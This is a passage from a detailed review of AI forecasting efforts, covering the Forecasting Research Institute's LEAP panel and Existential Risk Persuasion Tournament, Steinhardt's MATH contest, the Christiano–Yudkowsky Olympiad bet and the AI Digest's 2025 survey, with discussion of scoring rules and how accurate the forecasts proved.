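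*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) objects that a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Likewise, a person asked what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted should answer close to 0% or 100%, even if they think an eruption is 50% likely.

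The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found three different questions in the report. The panelists had answered one about the share of votes. A footnote described one about the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, and the main text presented the results as the probability of the scenario itself. These can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid and 20% if it weren't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

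0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

The calculation is the same if 90% and 20% are the expected shares of the vote, and 36% is then the best answer under the squared-error score that LEAP uses. With those same shares, an expert who answers 23% must believe that rapid progress is only about 4% likely. The shares are invented, so 4% isn't a correction of the published figure, but it shows how far the expected vote share can be from the probability of rapid progress.

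Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. The original report would have described their answers correctly by accident, but nobody can now tell which answers those were.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that asking a stubborn person what colleagues will say can reveal something beyond that person's fixed opinion. titotal accepted that scoring matters but also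 wanted a direct question about the probability. Without one, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. Karger also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. The error affected one of 18 questions, though that question was one of the few about AI progress in general.

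Bouchard also had a complaint that the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs of around eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Because the list had no slower option, respondents may have assumed at least this much progress. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. LEAP asked only one version of the question, so nobody can measure the effect the way they can with the ESPAI's paired wordings.

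Each scenario also combines scientific discovery with progress in other areas. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", and breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. AI had arguably moved past that description in mathematics by autumn 2026, four years before the panel is due to vote. Two panelists could therefore agree on all the facts in 2030 and still choose different scenarios, because one cares mostly about theorems and the other about household robots.

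## The standing expert panel: LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its panelists about AI every month for at least three years. Unlike ESPAI, which draws a new sample for each wave and never scores the answers, LEAP keeps the same panelists, gives them written resolution criteria and pays prizes for accuracy. It also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public, so readers can compare their forecasts with the experts'.

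### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The institute wanted people whom a policymaker would likely consult about AI.

| Group | Experts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 119 | Research staff at leading policy institutions |
| Computer science | 76 | Highly cited authors, and authors of top-rated conference papers |
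| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economics | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists, and people who attend conferences on the economics of AI |

The panelists are experts on AI and its effects. Some are mathematicians, but the institute did not recruit mathematicians or drug researchers as groups, even though Wave 2 included questions about their fields.

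The full list of candidates had about 4,000 names, so roughly one in twelve took part, a lower share than in any ESPAI wave. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people first invited but only 8% of the respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources towards improving the world, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues applied that label broadly, including to anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. They then weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the original list in age, experience, affiliation and several other respects. This roughly doubled the weight of each laboratory employee's answers. The headline results hardly changed, which is reassuring, but the laboratory staff who ignored the invitation may still have been more optimistic than their colleagues who accepted it.

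Of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, 60 took part. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The public group consists of about 1,400 people, mostly participants in the institute's earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

Panelists put in much more effort than ESPAI respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, and both groups wrote explanations of their answers. Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8, not counting any prizes.

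### How the institute scores a range

For many numerical questions, panelists give a median and also a 25th and a 75th percentile. A panelist whose 25th percentile for some test score is 40% thinks there is one chance in four that the result will be lower. The Brier score doesn't apply to such answers, so the institute uses a different penalty. Suppose a panelist gives q as the value for percentile τ (here 0.25), and the outcome is y. The penalty is

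τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

With q at 40%, the penalty is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points if the outcome is 60%, and 0.75 × 20 = 15 points if it is 20%. Overestimates are penalized three times as heavily as underestimates of the same size, which suits a 25th-percentile forecast because the panelist should expect the outcome to exceed it three times in four. Raising q by one point adds 1 − τ to the penalty whenever the outcome is lower and subtracts τ whenever it is higher. The expected penalty is smallest when the chance of a lower outcome is exactly τ, so the panelist does best by answering honestly.

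The prizes are a weak incentive for distant questions, because nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until then, and few people will work harder today for a possible prize in fifteen years. The institute instead identifies who is accurate on questions that resolve soon, then looks at those people's long-run forecasts. This works only if people who are accurate about the near term are also accurate about the long run, which the institute has said it will test.

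### The Millennium Prize question

Wave 2 ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, a few weeks after Google's system reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. According to LEAP's report on the wave, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. For mathematics, panelists gave the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

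Murphy and colleagues give the resolution criteria:

- The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially.
- The help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians from the relevant field agree that the AI's part is original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI".
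- If there is no credible report, the answer is "no".

The question doesn't require anyone to win the prize, but it still depends on the Clay Institute, which considers a solution only two years after publication and might prefer to say nothing official before then. The criteria also refer to what people could have produced without the AI, but don't say how long people would have had. Mathematicians might prove almost anything given another century, so the five judges would need to settle on some shorter period.

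The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For comparison, people had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the Clay Institute announced them. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25).

| By the end of | Any solution, at the rate of the past 25 years | Median expert: a solution by AI or with its substantial help |
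|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

Up to 2030, the median expert thought an AI-assisted solution about as likely as the old rate would make a solution of any kind. That doesn't mean that experts expected nothing from AI, since someone who did would have answered close to 0%. But it is a modest forecast. It fits a world in which mathematicians solve these problems as slowly as before and happen to use AI when they do. Only after 2030 did the typical forecast rise clearly above the old rate. (One solution in 25 years is a very small sample, so the true rate could easily have been half or double.)

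Experts disagreed widely around these medians. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%, the lowest tenth were 10% or below, and the highest tenth were 95% or above.

The groups, however, largely agreed with one another. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, as did superforecasters and the public. The expert groups also largely agreed on other questions. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them (7.8%). Chance alone would produce about 20. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, but they show no sign that company employees and professors had very different views of the future. Twenty of the 76 industry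 panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The medians are so similar that we can't learn much from them about whether specialists forecast better than superforecasters, but the individual answers could be more informative. The institute already had accuracy scores from other studies for many members of the public, and the less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium question, though the correlation was weak. If the question resolves "yes" in time, people who were more accurate in other studies will tend to have done slightly worse on this one.

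Murphy and colleagues also compare the panel's forecasts with those of the heads of AI companies. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. The panel seems to disagree, since it gives AI a 10% chance of helping with a Millennium problem by then. But a system could equal a typical prizewinner and still fail at problems that generations of prizewinners couldn't solve, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact.

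### Why panelists disagreed about mathematics

LEAP quotes and sorts the forecasters' written explanations, so readers can judge the arguments separately from the numbers. Many forecasters with high estimates relied on Hassabis's statement that his laboratory was close to a solution. They also pointed to the Olympiad medals and to rising scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. A mathematician on the panel replied that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. Others noted that AI systems solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

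The mathematician was right that the Olympiad is a different kind of challenge, but success at it might still predict success at research, because the same general improvement in reasoning could produce both. The argument from the hardest tier was weaker than it looked, because a low score only shows what the systems can do when they are tested. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier about a year later.

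Panelists also disagreed about what the problems would require. High forecasters stressed that computers can check mathematics, and that some of the problems, such as Navier–Stokes and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, suit numerical exploration or the search for patterns. Low forecasters thought that a solution would need new concepts. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. That fairly described 2025, when most of the research results credited to AI were small, but it supports a low forecast for 2040 only if one expects the limitation to last.

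Some low forecasters believed that language models match patterns and that creative mathematics needs an entirely new architecture. Several suggested neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. High forecasters expected gradual improvements to be enough, especially if a language model worked with people and with tools such as Lean. OpenAI's agents and the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis strongly support the high forecasters on this point, if one treats a language model with a proof checker as the existing approach. Anyone who calls that combination neurosymbolic could argue that the results favour neither side.

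A less common objection concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One panelist doubted that this could take a model beyond human experts, because somebody has to create the problems and a way to reward good answers. Proof checkers can verify a proof of a statement that no human has proved, so nobody needs to know the solution to reward it. But a person or program must still supply problems that are hard enough to teach the model something and easy enough for it to solve occasionally.

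Panelists with low forecasts also cited how long solutions and awards take. Only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, and its award came more than seven years after the solution. Many thought the two-year waiting period made a "yes" for 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. But the criteria require only a report from the Clay Institute, not a prize, so some of these panelists may have answered a harder question than the one asked. The waiting period is a good reason for a low 2027 forecast, but a poor one for 2030, because a solution published by the end of 2028 could still count even if the Clay Institute reported nothing for the full two years.

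Finally, some of the spread in the forecasts came from different readings of "substantially assist", despite the effort put into the wording. Many high forecasters counted any meaningful speedup of work that people and AI did together, while low forecasters tended to require a contribution that people couldn't have made. The written criteria favour the stricter reading.

### Drugs and papers

In Wave 2, panelists also forecast what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. "Recently approved" means approved in the forecast year or the year before. A drug counts as AI-discovered if its development made significant use of AI in ways that would probably have been impossible with 2022 AI. The starting figure was 0%, because the institute knew of no such drug on the US market.

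| Median forecast for | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | Similar to experts | Similar to experts | 45% |
| Public | 2.5% | Similar to experts | 15% |

The forecast for 2040 is one of the few on which superforecasters were much more optimistic than experts. As a group, they gave a one-in-four chance that the share would exceed 70%. The published explanations don't show why. Many forecasters who predicted a high share thought that AI would be a standard tool by 2040 and that the institute would apply its definition broadly. In that case, nearly every new drug might count as AI-discovered, including drugs that chemists would have found anyway. A high share would then show that the industry had adopted AI, not that AI had made a breakthrough. Several forecasters who predicted a low share asked whether older statistical methods would count.

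The background figures that the institute gave panelists make the early forecasts look rather high. Successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of human trials to approval. At that speed, a drug approved in 2029 or 2030 entered trials between about 2018 and 2020, when the kind of AI that the definition requires did not yet exist. The 5% forecast for 2030 therefore depends on unusually fast trials, emergency approvals or a loose reading of the definition. At the same speed, the drugs that will decide the 2040 question will enter trials around the end of the 2020s, so that forecast depends largely on what AI discovers in the next few years.

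In the first phase of trials, 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded, compared with historical averages of roughly 40–65%. In the second phase, about 40% succeeded, which is normal for the industry. If the first-phase rate rose from 50% to 85% and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would yield 70% more approved drugs, but none would arrive sooner. The evidence was also limited, because only 24 of these molecules had completed the first phase.

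Measuring the share by sales makes the result depend a good deal on luck. US regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, so roughly a hundred count as recent, and one with average sales makes up about 1% of the group's total sales. In its third year the average drug earns $600 million but the median drug only $260 million, so a few very successful drugs dominate. Some panelists pointed out that one AI-discovered blockbuster could push the share far above every median forecast in the table.

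Murphy and colleagues separate two reasons why the forecasts for a question spread out: each panelist is unsure, and panelists disagree with one another. They fit a probability curve to each person's three percentiles and use the identity

total variance = average variance within each person's curve + variance between people's means.

For drug sales in 2040, disagreement between panelists accounted for 52% of the total variance and individual uncertainty for 48%. The split was almost the same across all questions of this type. One panelist's range therefore covers only about half of the variance readers should allow for, because another equally qualified panelist would have put the range somewhere else.

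The question about scientific papers set an easier threshold. It asked what percentage of 2030 publications in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged", meaning that the abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords. In 2022, 3% of publications in physics and medicine and 2% in materials science qualified. Experts predicted about 30%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 50%. LEAP gives about 21% for the public. Footnotes in Murphy and colleagues' paper give higher medians: 32% to 37% for experts, depending on the field, and 27% to 30% for the public. By those figures, the gap between the two groups is fairly small.

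Several panelists pointed out that the percentage could fall while use of AI rises, because scientists may soon mention AI in their abstracts as rarely as they mention using a computer. A paper that criticises AI also counts as engaged. We would learn little about discoveries even from a perfect forecast of this percentage.

### Benchmarks for mathematics and programming

Benchmarks are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. A high score, like an Olympiad medal, isn't a discovery, but forecasts about benchmarks resolve much sooner than forecasts about theorems. In Wave 1, in summer 2025, the institute asked the panel to forecast the highest score that any AI system would reach on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's original test. Its problems have known answers and range from the level of a very good undergraduate to that of a specialist. Epoch AI later launched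 a collection of unsolved problems under the same name. When the institute wrote the question, the best score on the original test was 19%.

| Highest score by the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27–38% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41–70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 50% |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. About 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, compared with 6% of the public. Forecasters who predicted high scores noted that the leading systems were "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer, and that this approach was new enough to have plenty of room for improvement. Those who predicted low scores thought that the fastest gains were over, that there was too little high-quality mathematical text to train on, or that companies would lose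 interest in mathematics.

The best score reached 29% in August 2025 and was still there in November, close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year. Their forecasts for later years look much too low. Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, so it very probably exceeds 75% on the three easier tiers, about four years earlier than the median expert expected.

The official result could be lower than that suggests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction of errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Under the institute's criteria, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to have AI systems tested on the original April 2025 version. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could score only 58% on that version. Presumably many of the errors were less serious, but the forecasters who expected 90% or more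 could lose points because the test was faulty.

Wave 4, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development, particularly whether AI systems would speed up the work of improving AI. One question was about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

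The size of this miss calls for some caution. According to a comment below the institute's article, the section had only 15 problems, and each of the four leading systems had previously solved just one. GPT-5.2 solved five, three of which at least one older system had already solved. On so small a test, the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. The experts still underestimated the pace of progress, since they had expected the score to take years to reach a level that one new model reached at once. However, a quarter of the panel's superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

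The other results that the institute highlighted from Wave 4 concern data centres, hiring and company valuations. These may show whether AI is changing how technology companies work, but they are little evidence of whether it is making discoveries.

### How panelists have revised their answers

LEAP surveys the same panelists repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers with those from Wave 1, about nine months earlier. Panelists predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale they used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

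Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average moved by only 0.07. Superforecasters started out more sceptical than experts and closed about half of the gap. Some individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. 15% of participants raised theirs by more than a full level, 11% lowered theirs by as much, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

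The shift is small given how quickly AI systems improved over those nine months. Panelists may have already expected that improvement, wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers, or thought that better AI models won't change society much by 2040. The scale has no resolution criteria, so nobody will be able to say which group was right.

Wave 8 took place before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, and it didn't repeat the Millennium question. The institute planned to start repeating its early questions in the panel's second year, which began in June 2026, but it is unclear whether it has asked this one again since September or decided how to resolve it. The same wording would no longer reveal much about what panelists expect from AI, because their answers for 2027 would mostly be guesses about how soon the Clay Mathematics Institute is willing to call a problem solved.

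## Forecasting tournaments and scored surveys

A forecasting tournament ranks people by their accuracy and usually pays the most accurate more. LEAP pays for accuracy too, but some tournaments also make participants argue with one another before they settle on a probability. These tournaments combine the exchange of reasons in a Delphi panel with the scoring that RAND's panels and the ESPAI lacked. AI Impacts looks for respondents who resemble a whole profession, while tournament organisers look for people who are likely to be right or who know something useful, so tournament results don't show what any profession thinks.

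Many of the questions concern events a few years away, because participants want to know how they did. The questions about AI have mostly covered benchmark scores and contest medals. The closest event to a discovery in these records is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody in 2022 was scored on whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

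The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In the recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasts in a randomised trial.

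Over four stages, participants worked first alone and then in teams. They wrote their reasons, read other people's, and could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Prizes rewarded explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate.

For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say, so scoring doesn't have to wait for the outcome. The hope is that people who understand a question well also understand how others will see it. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together,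 so the score may partly measure how well they know each other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side's arguments had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on distant questions, where they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result.

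Some participants gave a more mundane explanation. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one recalled that his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback on his notes often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A commenter also reported that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been more willing than their colleagues to entertain strange ideas about the future.

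### What participants expected from AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. Four of the outcomes concerned AI systems' performance on tests. Three involved the benchmarks MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics contests; MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to professional level; and QuALITY, which consists of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was an Olympiad gold medal. The probabilities come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the report.

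| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had done it. OpenAI said its model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*).

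On this question, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has 0.84. Both scores are terrible, though the experts' is better. The early probabilities are also surprisingly low given each group's median year. If superforecasters had thought gold equally likely in each year until it happened, their median of 2035 would imply a chance of about 15% by July 2025, but they gave 2.3%. The experts' 8.6% is less than half of what the same calculation gives for their median of 2030. The superforecasters evidently thought that AI had to get through several stages first, and were fairly sure it could not do so in three years.

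Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so a single ratio between 2 and 4 probably reflects the strength of the evidence better.

Experts weren't more accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions help to explain why. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more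 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, and the rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

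A rule that always predicts no change can score well in a tournament where most questions resolve that way, but it is nearly useless for forecasting breakthroughs because it misses every one.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust by checking who had been accurate in the short run. The two groups disagreed a great deal about the long run. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. When the institute sorted participants into four bands by short-run accuracy, estimates of long-run risk did not differ consistently between the bands. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

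The most likely reason is that people who disagreed about 2100 had made similar predictions for 2024. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. If a worried and an unworried forecaster both predict the same test score next year, the actual score cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

The XPT accuracy results neither settle the argument about AI risk nor show that every long-run view is equally credible. The scores combine questions about AI with others about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. The experts, who were more worried about AI, did better on the AI questions alone, but this is weak evidence because it compares only two groups on four closely related results, and the groups differ in many other ways.

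LEAP plans to judge distant forecasts by their makers' accuracy on near-term questions, and the finding is a reason for caution about doing this with forecasts of discovery. The XPT does not yet support the approach, although it tested views on catastrophe rather than dates for theorems. The institute can test this again in 2030, when the next batch of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

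### Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH

A year before the XPT, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who helped create the MATH benchmark, paid for a contest to forecast AI scores on it. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters win money for accuracy. In August 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters predicted that the best score on 30 June would be 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had expected the problems to stay hard for machines, and was startled by the forecast of more than 50% by 2025.

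On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast resolved, Google published results for a language model called Minerva, which scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected almost exactly that score, but three years later. The timing was reportedly a coincidence. Had Google waited one more day, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic.

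The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per question for each participant, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Both could have contributed to the errors. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a 2026 forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, and Minerva's score four years before that date was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast.

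In the second year, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts and wrote down his reasoning beforehand. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. When he reviewed his reasoning, he found that he had correctly named most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data. Reviewing the reasoning is an unusually good way to learn from a forecast, because a forecast can be accurate for the wrong reasons.

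Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd level with himself, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. The XPT had asked about 2024, which had not yet arrived, so he judged its forecasts partly by how plausible they looked to Metaculus forecasters in 2023. The XPT's superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, when Minerva was about to reach 50% or had just done so. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts may have ranked higher simply because they heard about Minerva sooner.

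One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did. This kept the best-informed forecast out of the sample.

### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. In November 2021, while looking for something to bet on, they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually selected problem six.

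The wording still left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before that summer's contest. On the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued for his version because it was more precise. If the first capable system had appeared in October 2025, the two men could have disagreed about who had won. The announcements came in July, the market resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

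They were playing for credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by two to one, or one bit of information. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only

(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.1 to 1,

about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted them equally might now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Christiano first suggested this adjustment and then withdrew it, on the sensible ground that neither man had thought carefully about the question. It is also worth remembering that both of them considered gold unlikely, if Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16%. (He had said "at least".)

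Christiano said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He was less willing to treat the bet as a test of whether progress follows trends, because so few people had worked on automated theorem proving that he saw almost no trend to extend.

Luck also played a part in the medal. Christiano and several commenters noted that the Olympiad's difficulty for a machine varies a lot from year to year. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought a program built to solve geometry problems and equations by brute force might have scored 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 problems, even if it had no talent for other kinds of problems. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than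 problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If one of the five had been harder, the same models might have won silver, and Christiano might have won the bet. His more confident prediction, about the hardest problem, held through 2025.

### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed its readers about what would happen in AI in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of rapid AI progress. Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human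 extinction.

The survey had written resolution criteria and a public ranking, but no four-month debate. Five of its questions were about benchmarks that Epoch AI considers relevant to automating AI research. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, which changed some of the starting figures.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time (after o3) | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
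|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with known answers) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-bench and about 13 too low on OSWorld. The largest error was on Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. Some respondents had reasoned that the tasks were hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which would attract scrutiny.

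LEAP's experts answered a similar FrontierMath question in the summer of 2025, with only months to go, and their median was 31%. The AI Digest's respondents answered much earlier and came closer to the result, but this was partly luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

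Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench contained it, so those ranges were slightly too wide, compared with 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The ranges were well calibrated by the standards of this subject, although fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable one.

Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their 80% ranges included it. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or technological progress as the country's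 most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

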